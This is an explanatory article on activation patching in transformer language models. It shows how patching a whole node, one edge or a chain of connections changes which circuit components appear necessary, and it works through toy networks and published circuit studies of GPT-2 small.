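# How the level of activation patching changes which parts of a language model's circuit appear necessary

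## What activation patching measures and what "necessary" can mean

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the values that part took on another input, and measures how the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into mechanisms a person can follow. Much of this work aims to find circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour.

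Papers on circuits often call the parts they find "necessary", but the word covers several different findings. Which of these an experiment supports depends partly on whether the experimenter replaced a whole component, one connection between two components, or a chain of connections. The same component can look necessary under one of these interventions and dispensable under another.

### The transformer as a graph

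Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, because each layer of the model updates it and passes it on. Two kinds of component do the updating. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes a weight for its own position and for each earlier one, combines what the stream holds there in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time and adds its result there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the passage through a layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

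x_mid = x_in + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads)

x_out = x_mid + (output of the layer's MLP block)

Each component adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so a later component can undo an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model considers it as the next token. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step near the end, with one term for each head, each MLP block and the original input.

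This additive layout lets researchers draw the model as a graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which each attention head and each MLP block is a node, and an edge runs from one node to a later one that reads its output from the stream. Because the stream carries every component's output forward, a component in the first layer has an edge to every component in every later layer and to the model's output. A circuit is a subgraph of this dense graph.

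### One patching experiment

The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) named the task of completing such sentences indirect object identification (IOI) and studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Its main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name (here Mary) minus the logit of the wrong one (John). Across 100,000 prompts of this kind, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 means that the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

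The experiment also needs a corrupted prompt, which matches the clean one but lacks the information that determines the answer. An example is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", which has the same grammar but contains nothing that favours Mary over John. To test a single attention head, the experimenter makes three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the John and Mary prompt, and the experimenter records the logit difference.
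2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Alice and Bob prompt, and the experimenter saves the head's output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the John and Mary prompt again, but when the computation reaches the chosen head, the experimenter swaps in the saved output. Everything after that point runs as normal on the altered stream.

The head's effect is the clean logit difference minus the patched one. If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 2.5, the effect is 1.0, which includes any changes the patch caused in later components. Repeating the procedure for all 144 heads shows where the behaviour is sensitive to patching.

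Activation patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A head that signals that the next word should be a name does so for both Alice and Bob, so patching it changes nothing, however much the model relies on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds components that distinguish the two people but misses any that register that the answer is a country. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines which components patching can find. Changing only the second "John" to "Mary" switches the correct answer to the other name while keeping both names in the prompt, so patching finds the components that carry the identity and position of the indirect object. Replacing all three names reveals a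 wider range of components.

The choice of measure also matters. The logit difference ignores anything that raises both names equally, and it is close to linear in the residual stream, so a contribution of a given size counts about the same whatever the other components are doing. This isn't true of probability. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, a patch can improve the logit difference just by lowering the logit of the wrong answer.

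### Noising, denoising and the replacement value

The experiment above put corrupted values into a clean run, which researchers call noising. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run to find which patches restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour and denoising as a test of whether they are sufficient to restore it, but they warn that the two are not symmetric.

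Noising and denoising can identify different components, even in a small circuit. Suppose component C passes on the right answer only when both A and B supply their part. Noising either A or B stops C, so noising finds all three components. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B still carries its corrupted value. Now suppose C needs only one of A and B. Denoising either one restores the answer, but noising A has no effect, because B is enough for C. A component can therefore contribute to the answer on every clean prompt and still show no effect under noising.

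Denoising has a different limitation. Restoring a late component's clean output can recover the behaviour by itself, because that output already contains what earlier components fed into it. The earlier components then seem unnecessary, even though the model needed them to compute that output.

The experimenter also has to decide what replaces the original activation. There are three common choices, which the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still lists as the standard interventions.

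Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. It is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside the model, and later components may depend on the output having its usual average size. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over many prompts. This removes information that varies across those prompts and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names rather than IOI prompts, because every IOI prompt repeats a name and the average would have kept the information that a name had occurred twice. They averaged within each sentence template so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

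Resample ablation, called interchange ablation in the survey, replaces an activation with one from another prompt, as in the Alice and Bob experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching from a corrupted prompt, partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its usual states. When a component is found to be necessary, it is necessary only relative to the replacement used. For example, a head whose output is the same on every prompt may appear necessary under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

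### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI behaviour backwards from the output using path patching, a variant of activation patching that confines a replacement to chosen routes. They found 26 attention heads in seven groups. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

| Group | Heads | Role on the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
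|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first, using the previous token heads' record, and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", collect the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
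| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | At the final "to", push down the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are out of action |

The circuit includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout, so their results show which heads matter when the MLP blocks are working. Researchers still use the task as a testbed. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines GPT-2 small on the same sentence.

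### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria to judge whether they had found the right heads. M is the whole model and C is the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when all heads outside the circuit are mean-ablated. M \ K and C \ K are the model and the circuit with a set of heads K knocked out.

Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs like the model:

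|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The IOI circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference by this measure. But a faithful circuit can leave out half of the story. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical sub-circuits side by side and needs only one of them to succeed. Either sub-circuit is faithful alone, yet the model uses both. Completeness is meant to catch the omission. It asks that circuit and model stay alike under damage:

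|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of C.

Suppose C contains only one of the twin sub-circuits, and let K be all of C. Removing K leaves the circuit empty, so it fails, but the full model can still do the task using the other twin. This difference in performance shows that C is missing a sub-circuit.

Minimality is supposed to exclude passengers:

for every head v in C, there should be some set K of other heads in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

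A head passes if removing it makes a difference after the experimenter has removed some suitably chosen set K of other heads. For example, with one of the two previous token heads already out of the circuit, removing the other lowers the logit difference from 2.28 to 1.31. This effect is substantial, but it was measured in a damaged circuit, with the rest of the model's heads ablated, which is very different from the working model.

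This form of minimality can also count nodes as necessary when the task could be done without them. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a study from a research training programme, Niels and Iván construct a model with a node A that does the whole task, plus two nodes that always output +1 and −1. The model sums all the outputs, so the two constants cancel, but removing only one of them makes the answer wrong. All three nodes therefore pass the test, and the full model counts as faithful, complete and minimal, although A alone would do. If the two constants are treated as a single node, removing that node changes nothing, so the model is no longer minimal. Whether the constants appear necessary thus depends on the size of the unit being removed, even though the model's computation is the same.

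Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality. A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one element whose removal breaks it, and locally minimal if removing any single element breaks it. It is subset-minimal if removing any set of its elements, of whatever size, breaks it, and cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network is smaller. Their example is a network with two binary inputs, x1 and x2, whose task is to output x2. It combines the outputs of six nodes by exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Node v1 outputs x2, v2 and v3 both output x1, v4 and v5 both output x1 XOR x2, and v6 always outputs 0. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal because removing any one node makes its output wrong. It is not subset-minimal, because removing v2 and v3 together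 leaves v1, which is correct by itself.

### Four senses of "necessary"

Researchers use "necessary" in different ways. *Certified Circuits* (2026) says that circuit discovery aims to find a subgraph whose components are "necessary and/or sufficient" for the behaviour. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) says that researchers often make a more specific demand, that ablating each node in a circuit changes the output. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, distinguish the units shared by all minimal sufficient circuits from the units that are necessary "in the current configuration of the network".

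Another toy model from Niels and Iván has two sub-tasks. Node A performs one. Node B1 normally performs the other, and B2 takes over if B1 fails. The full model scores 1, and it still does if only B1 or only B2 is removed. It scores 0.5 if A is removed, or if both B1 and B2 are.

| Sense | What it takes | Example in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Singly necessary | Patching this unit alone in the intact model damages the behaviour | A: the score falls from 1 to 0.5 |
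| Jointly necessary | Removing a whole set of units destroys the behaviour | B1 and B2 as a pair: without both, their sub-task fails |
| Conditionally necessary | Patching this unit damages the behaviour once certain other units are gone | B1, once B2 is gone |
| Indispensable | The unit is present in every circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour | A: both {A, B1} and {A, B2} contain it |

Ordinary noising corrupts one component at a time, so it tests for single necessity. Backup heads can pass Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion because it tests for conditional necessity.

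In the toy model, A is both singly necessary and indispensable, but these are different properties. Every indispensable unit is singly necessary, because it belongs to every sufficient circuit. The model without it therefore cannot be sufficient, so patching it alone must do damage. In the XOR network, however, all five nodes v1 to v5 are singly necessary and none is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full network gives wrong answers, yet v1 alone computes the right output, and so does the pair v2 and v4. Since these two circuits have no node in common, no node belongs to every sufficient circuit.

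The two senses of "necessary" coincide if faithfulness is what Hadad and colleagues call monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness in language models is not guaranteed to be monotonic. For example, the negative name movers in the IOI circuit lower the logit difference, so including them can lower a circuit's score. Damage from patching a single unit is therefore good evidence that the intact model relies on that unit, but weaker evidence that the model's other components couldn't do the task without it.

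Indispensability is also much easier to refute than to establish. A single sufficient circuit that lacks the unit refutes it. Establishing it directly would require searching through the sufficient circuits, and the number of candidate subsets doubles with each component added to the graph.

### What removing a whole circuit establishes

A common way to argue that a circuit is necessary is to remove all of it, leave the rest of the model running, and show that the behaviour disappears. In the toy model, the circuit {A, B1} is faithful, with a score of 1. Removing it leaves only B2 and gives a score of 0.5, so the circuit seems to pass the test. But removing A alone also gives 0.5, and the model performs perfectly well without B1. B1 appears necessary in this test only because it was removed together with A.

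Hadad and colleagues' notion of a blocking set makes the reason precise. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit anywhere in the network. A group is a blocking set exactly when it includes at least one component of every faithful circuit. The toy model has two minimal blocking sets, {A} and {B1, B2}, and any larger set that contains one of them also blocks the behaviour. The whole model therefore passes the removal test trivially, and as long as faithfulness is monotonic, an experimenter could add irrelevant heads to a circuit without worsening its result.

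The same limit applies to results from trained language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits, which are sets of edges, for subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun) from five Pythia models. On average, the circuits retain between 89.5% and 93.8% of the full model's accuracy. Removing a circuit's edges while keeping all the others leaves an accuracy of at most 0.89%. The researchers therefore call the circuits "sufficient and necessary", which is fair for each circuit as a whole but does not mean that each edge is necessary. When they repeated the extraction on new samples of the same kind of prompt, they got a different set of edges. In the largest model, two such circuits shared on average only 59% of the edges that appeared in either. An edge that appears in only one of two circuits cannot be necessary for the roughly nine-tenths of the accuracy that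 both retain.

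## Patching a node, an edge or a path

All later components can read a component's output from the residual stream, so an experimenter who replaces that output must also choose which of them receive the replacement. Node patching sends it to all of them, and edge patching sends it to only one. Path patching sends it along a chosen chain of components, and every component off the chain keeps its original value.

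### Three procedures

A_clean and A_corr are the outputs of a component A in unpatched runs on the clean and corrupted prompts, respectively. The procedures below are forms of noising, and swapping the two prompts gives the denoising versions.

Node patching is the single-head experiment already described, in which A_corr replaces A_clean in the residual stream and the experimenter freezes no other activations. The change can therefore affect a later component B both directly, because B reads A_corr from the stream, and indirectly, because B also reads the outputs of components between A and B, which A_corr has changed.

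Edge patching from A to B takes three steps. Let in(B) be B's input in the clean run, which is the sum of the original input and the outputs of all components before B.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save A_clean and A_corr.
2. Run it on the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches B, change what B reads to in(B) − A_clean + A_corr. Leave A_clean in the stream for every other component.
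3. Let B compute its new output, and let everything after B run as normal.

The components between A and B still read A_clean, so they keep their clean values without being frozen. The components after B respond to B's new output, whether it reaches them directly or through other components.

Path patching also controls those later routes. After saving the clean run and A_corr, the experimenter patches the chain from A through B to the output in two steps.

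1. Compute B's response to the edge patch: B_new = B(in(B) − A_clean + A_corr).
2. Freeze every other component at its clean value, and change what the output layer reads to in(output) − B_clean + B_new.

Components between B and the output still receive B_clean, so B's change reaches the logits only through the direct path. Patching a longer chain requires repeating the first step for each link.

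| Intervention | What the experimenter replaces | What the model recomputes | What stays at its clean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node A | A's output, for every reader | Everything after A | Nothing after A |
| Edge A → B | A's output, as B reads it | B and everything after B | A's output, for every other reader |
| Path A → B → output | A's output as B reads it, then B's output as the output layer reads it | B and the logits | Every other component |

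Wang and colleagues introduced the term "path patching" for a slightly different procedure with four runs. The first two save all activations on the new and the original prompt. The third uses the original prompt, freezes every attention head except the chosen sender, replaces the sender's output with its output from the new prompt, and records the resulting inputs to the chosen receivers. The fourth gives the receivers those inputs and recomputes everything after them. Apart from its treatment of MLP blocks, this procedure is an edge patch as defined above, because the receivers' changes spread freely.

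The third run recomputes the MLP blocks, so a "direct" effect in this scheme includes paths through them. In GPT-2 small, head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0, and the last layer is layer 11. Three MLP blocks therefore lie between this head and the output, in layers 9, 10 and 11. A signal can enter or bypass each block, so eight routes count as one direct connection.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the patching methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in whether they patched nodes, edges or paths, and in the replacement value, token positions and direction of patching.

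### Total, direct and path-specific effects

The distinction between these interventions comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics used to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives the example of estimating how much of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attack risk does not involve high blood pressure. Robins and Greenland formalised this quantity in 1992 as the pure direct effect, which later authors call the natural direct effect.

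An analyst can isolate a direct effect by holding the intermediate variable constant, but in a nonlinear system, holding variables constant does not isolate the indirect effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) therefore defines the effect that travels along a restricted set of paths without controlling the variables on the other paths. Pearl does this by letting an intermediate variable take the value it would have had under a different treatment.

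Suppose A affects the output Y both directly and through M. Let M(a) be the value of M when A has the value a, and let Y(a, m) be the output when Y receives a directly from A and m from M. Comparing the clean value a with the corrupted value a′ gives three quantities, with signs chosen so that damage is positive.

- The total effect is Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′)). Patching node A measures it.
- The natural direct effect is Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a)). Patching the edge from A to the output measures it.
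- The natural indirect effect is Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)). Patching the edge from A to M measures it.

A path-specific effect extends the idea to any chosen set of paths. In *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) show that every node intervention is a special case of an edge intervention, and every edge intervention is a special case of a path intervention. In a language model, patching all of A's outgoing edges at once therefore has exactly the same result as patching A.

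Path-specific effects are often impossible to estimate in studies of people. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl identified the obstacle in 2005, and *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) states their condition. The problem occurs when the treatment affects a variable W along a path under study, and W affects the outcome along both a path under study and a path the analyst wants to switch off. Statisticians call W a recanting witness. It would need its treated value on the first of these paths to the outcome and its untreated value on the second, but no one can observe the same patient in both conditions at once.

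This obstacle does not arise in a neural network, because the experimenter can compute W under both conditions and send each result where it is needed. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen mention that such a construction may be possible for logic gates in a digital circuit, and a language model's components are similar in this respect. Path effects in a network can therefore be measured exactly for a given pair of prompts, but this does not settle what they imply about the network's normal operation.

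### The treeified network and causal scrubbing

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of paths from input to output. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. Their example has two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its result to what it read:

G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

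The input x appears four times, once for each path. The rewritten network gives each appearance its own label:

G_T(x1, x2, x3, x4) = f1(f0(x1) + x2) + f0(x3) + x4

When all four copies of the input are equal, G_T gives the same output as G. To patch only the path that runs through f0 and then f1, the experimenter sets x1 to the corrupted input and leaves the other three clean. One copy of f0 then receives the corrupted input and the other receives the clean input. Researchers call this network "treeified" because its graph is a tree, in which each component's output feeds into at most one other component.

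In a linear network, each path adds a separate term to the output. Ferrando and colleagues show this for a simplified transformer with two attention heads and fixed attention, whose logits are an exact sum of four path terms. In the example above, f1 receives f0(x1) and x2 together. If f1 is nonlinear, the effect of changing x1 depends on x2, so the paths no longer have separate effects.

A hypothesis in this framework is a list of paths that supposedly matter. The experimenter gives those paths the clean input and all the others the corrupted one, then measures how much the output differs from the intact model's. The mean size of this difference is the average unexplained effect. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this effect to the mean difference when every path is corrupted. It is 100% if the listed paths reproduce the model's output on every example, and it can fall below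 zero.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the same tree to test a more detailed hypothesis, about both which paths matter and what information each component on them carries. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain head carries only the first year mentioned in a sentence. The experimenter can replace the head's input with a different sentence that mentions the same year first. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still show the behaviour. Inputs that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can come from any sentence in the dataset. The experimenter makes all the permitted replacements throughout the tree at once, so the output depends on many prompts that agree only where the hypothesis requires.

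Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a special case of causal scrubbing that involves no claim about what the components represent. It also takes less computation, because each test needs only two inputs. Branches that receive the same input produce the same values, so the software can compute them once and reuse them. The computation needed for a full treeified evaluation grows much faster. Miller and colleagues left this evaluation out of their experiments because the number of paths rises exponentially with the number of layers.

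### Counting the units in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. This gives 12 × 13 = 156 components, or 158 nodes when the input and output are included.

An edge connects every pair of these nodes except heads in the same layer, which run in parallel and cannot use each other's output. The 158 nodes form 158 × 157 / 2 = 12,403 pairs. Each of the 12 layers has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs of heads, and subtracting all 792 of these leaves 11,611 edges.

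This count treats each head as having one input, but a head reads the stream separately to compute its queries, keys and values. It attends to positions whose keys match its query, and copies information from their values. Splitting each of the 10,440 edges that end at a head into three raises the total from 11,611 to 32,491.

In each layer, a signal can pass through one of 12 attention heads or bypass them all, which gives 13 options. It can then pass through the MLP block or bypass it, which doubles the number to 26. Twelve layers give 26^12 paths, or about 9.5 × 10^16, again without splitting the heads' inputs. Testing each path once would take about three million years at a thousand tests per second. All these counts ignore token positions and would be larger if they included them.

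The number of connections covered by a patching result for one node depends on the node's layer. A head in the first layer has 145 outgoing edges and about 7.3 × 10^15 paths to the output. A head in the last layer has two outgoing edges, one to the output and one to the last MLP block, which give it two paths to the output.

### Two toy networks in which the levels disagree

In the cancelling network, a component A feeds a component B, and the output is the sum of the two:

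B = −0.8A

y = A + B

On the clean prompt A is 1, and on the corrupted prompt it is 0.

| Patch | A as the output reads it | A as B reads it | B | y | Drop in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Node A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Edge from A to the output | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| Edge from A to B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

An experimenter who ignores effects smaller than 0.5 would conclude that A is unnecessary but both of its edges matter. One edge carries the signal, and the effect through the other cancels most of it. Node patching removes both together, so the measured effect is only the small remainder.

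Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same kind of structure, in which one component affects the output directly while a second reads the first's output and boosts or cancels the signal. Alternatively, the first component may act only through the second. They point out that patching the whole component cannot distinguish these arrangements, whereas path patching shows whether a direct connection exists.

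The right level of patching depends on the question. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues discuss a similar pair of paths that almost cancel on every input in the dataset. Each path appears important when tested alone, but the pair appears unimportant when tested together. They consider it reasonable to leave both paths out of an explanation of the model's behavior on that dataset, but warn that the cancellation may not hold on other inputs. However, an explanation of how the network works would miss most of its activity if it left out both paths.

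The copying network shows the opposite pattern. Components B and C both copy A, and the output takes the larger:

B = A and C = A

y = max(B, C)

With A at 1, the output is 1. Patching node A sets both B and C to 0, so the output falls to 0 and the effect is 1. Patching the edge from A to B sets B to 0, but C is still 1, so the output stays at 1. Patching the edge from A to C has no effect either. A is singly necessary, but neither of its edges is. The two edges are jointly necessary, and each is conditionally necessary once the other is corrupted.

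A small effect at one level therefore does not imply a small effect at the other. When effects add, the node effect can still be calculated from the edge effects. In the cancelling network, for example, the edge effects of 1.0 and −0.8 sum to the node effect of 0.2. The edge effects cannot be calculated from the node effect, because many pairs of numbers sum to 0.2. In the copying network, effects do not add. Every edge effect is 0 but the node effect is 1, so even a complete list of edge effects is misleading.

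### How researchers traced the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues searched backward for the IOI circuit in stages. At each stage, they looked for heads that directly affected the ones they had just found. They used corrupted prompts with three random names and averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

1. They first patched the connection from each head to the logits at the final word, "to". Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop, and these became the name movers. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large rise, and these became the negative name movers.
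2. They next looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries. The values seemed only to copy names, and the keys for "Mary" came from too early in the sentence to contain much information about the task. Four heads stood out, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching their connections to the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", so Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads.
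3. They then patched connections into the S-inhibition heads' values at the second "John". This revealed two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. A test of the S-inhibition heads' keys added three more heads with less distinct attention patterns, one of which they classed as a duplicate token head and two as induction heads.
4. Finally, they patched connections into the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John", and found the two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

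The researchers used edge-level evidence to decide where to look at each stage, but they needed other tests to find out what the heads did. To check that the name movers copy names, for example, they fed each one the representation of a name and looked at which tokens its output favoured. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They also returned to node patching to find out what the S-inhibition heads transmit, replacing the heads' whole outputs with those from prompts that reversed either the identity of the repeated name or its position. Without patching, the logit difference was 3.55. Reversing the identity signal lowered it to 1.77, reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The heads therefore carry both kinds of information, and position has the greater effect. Whole-output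 patching suited this question because the later heads affect one another, and path patching would have excluded those interactions.

The search had one important gap. Path patching in the intact model did not reveal the backup name movers.

### Testing an account of induction heads

Induction heads continue sequences that have appeared before. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the model predicts "athan", because "athan" followed "N" earlier. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues proposed a simple mechanism in which the induction head works with a previous token head, as in the IOI circuit. The previous token head records at "athan" that the token before it was "N". At the second "N", the induction head uses this record to attend to "athan" and copies it to the output.

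Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested how much of the behaviour this mechanism explains. They used a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks, trained on web text. Attention patterns suggested that head 0.0 was a previous token head and that heads 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads. They tested on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 held-out texts and measured the change in loss, which reflects how poorly the model predicts the next token. On their scale, an explanation scores 0% if it is as inaccurate as claiming that the two induction heads don't matter.

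The simplest hypothesis let the induction heads read three things from the clean text: the current token through their queries, the previous token head's output through their keys, and the token to copy through their values. It explained only 28.2% of the effect. The researchers then added paths in three rounds.

| Hypothesis | What it allowed the induction heads to read | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
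| Initial | The current token and the token to copy directly, and the earlier match through head 0.0 | 28.2% |
| Positional | The relevant tokens through any of the eight first-layer heads as well | 48.6% |
| Long | A window of three tokens for queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Final | The token to copy through head 1.5's keys as well | 73.5% |

Each round responded to a specific failure. The first-layer heads often attend to the current token and pass on a transformed copy of it. When the researchers tested queries alone, allowing these extra routes into the queries raised the proportion explained from 48.7% to 72.6%. Doing the same for the keys made little difference, which suggested that the keys also used earlier tokens. They would need that information to match a run of tokens rather than a single one.

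The last round came from looking at individual words. The patched model did badly on names such as "Newport" when they had already appeared in the text. Head 1.5 seemed to be copying words that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding token matched. Consistent with this, the long hypothesis left about 24% of the baseline effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, compared with 54% on repeated uncommon words.

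Patching all of head 1.5 would have shown only that the head mattered, without separating its two functions or the paths that supply them. The percentages are still evidence that the listed paths are sufficient, not that they are necessary, because the experimenters kept those paths and corrupted the rest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate the difference with a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any set that contains a majority fully explains the behaviour, but no individual component is necessary.

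### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. They scored the model by taking the total probability it gave to years after the start year and subtracting the total probability it gave to the others. GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on 10,000 sentences.

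The corrupted prompt changed the start year to 01, so that patching a component would push the model toward years above 01 and raise the probability of wrong answers. As in the IOI study, the researchers began at the output, patching each component's direct connection to the logits. The main contributors were the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 and attention head 9.1. MLP blocks cannot read the start year from its earlier position, so the researchers patched connections into them and found seven attention heads that supply it.

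The procedure depended on the paths through which a component could affect the logits. MLP 10, for instance, affects them both directly and through MLP 11. To learn which components act through MLP 10, the researchers patched both of these paths together. They then separated the MLPs' own direct effects from their indirect ones.

| MLP block | Fall in performance when its direct connection to the logits is patched | Fall when its connections through later MLP blocks are patched |
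|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Not separately reported | None possible |

MLP 8 looks like a minor part of the circuit when judged only by its direct connection, but its indirect effect is larger than that of any other block. When the researchers translated each block's output into scores for possible years, MLPs 9 and 10 raised the scores of years after the start year, but MLP 8 did not. Both results suggest that MLP 8's output serves mainly as input to the other blocks.

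To test the finished circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the clean sentence only to the paths in the circuit and the 01 sentence to everything else. The model scored 72.7%. When they swapped the two inputs, the score fell to −36.6%, and they concluded that the circuit was necessary as well as mostly sufficient. The swapped test shows that the paths are necessary as a group, but part of the drop comes from the replacement input, because the circuit promotes years that are too early when it receives the 01 sentence. Other circuits of similar size scored very badly if they had no complete route from the input through the heads and the MLP blocks to the logits. If they had at least one, the score rose with each additional component they shared with the original circuit.

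Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached a compatible result on a related task. They prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 40-", where a larger number should follow. When they left all the MLP blocks intact but only two of the 144 attention heads, 9.1 and 8.8, they recovered 72.8% by their measure. Both heads belong to the greater-than circuit.

These studies examined small models, and researchers chose most of the paths by hand. Later work automated the search over edges.

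### Can a patched edge tell us about the working model?

In an edge-patched run, one component receives A's corrupted output while all the others receive its clean output. An unmodified transformer may be unable to do this on its own. *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, within a token position, transformers can switch whole attention heads on and off but not single connections between them. A head can effectively switch itself off by attending to an uninformative token, which makes its output nearly zero for every later head.

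They write the strength of the connection from head i to an input of a later head j as a fixed weight multiplied by g_i g′_j, where g_i depends on whether the sending head is on and g′_j on whether the receiving head is on. Suppose the fixed weights allow heads 1 and 3 each to reach two later heads, P and Q. If the model needs the connections from 1 to P and from 3 to Q, all four heads must be on, so the connections from 1 to Q and from 3 to P are also active.

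Xiao and colleagues use this result to motivate a new architecture that can choose its connections separately at each token. They do not discuss patching, but the result supports an objection to edge patching. If the model never changes one connection alone, patching an edge gives later components input unlike what they received in training, and a large effect could reflect their response to that unfamiliar input. In the cancelling network, for example, the intact output stays between 0 and 0.2 as A varies between 0 and 1, but patching the network's edges produces outputs of −0.8 and 1.0.

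The proof is less damaging than it may seem, because it leaves out the MLP blocks. Xiao and colleagues show that an MLP block could in principle copy a head's output into a part of the residual stream that only one later head reads, although their construction needs a very large number of neurons. Resample ablation also delivers an output that the sending head produces on another prompt, rather than switching the connection off. Node patching has a milder form of the same problem, since it puts one head's output from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt.

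Path patching is designed to isolate a route. Hanna and colleagues chose it because changing a whole component affects everything downstream, and they wanted to know which connections were responsible. The experiment can show that MLP 8 works mainly through later blocks, even though the model cannot separate those routes itself.

The objection is stronger against claims of necessity. An edge effect shows how strongly the output depends on a signal arriving by one route while the other routes stay unchanged. If a component stopped supplying its signal, every component that reads it would lose it at once. Node patching tests that failure more closely, and in the cancelling network it predicts a loss of 0.2, compared with 1.0 from patching only the edge to the output.

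## Backup components and self-repair

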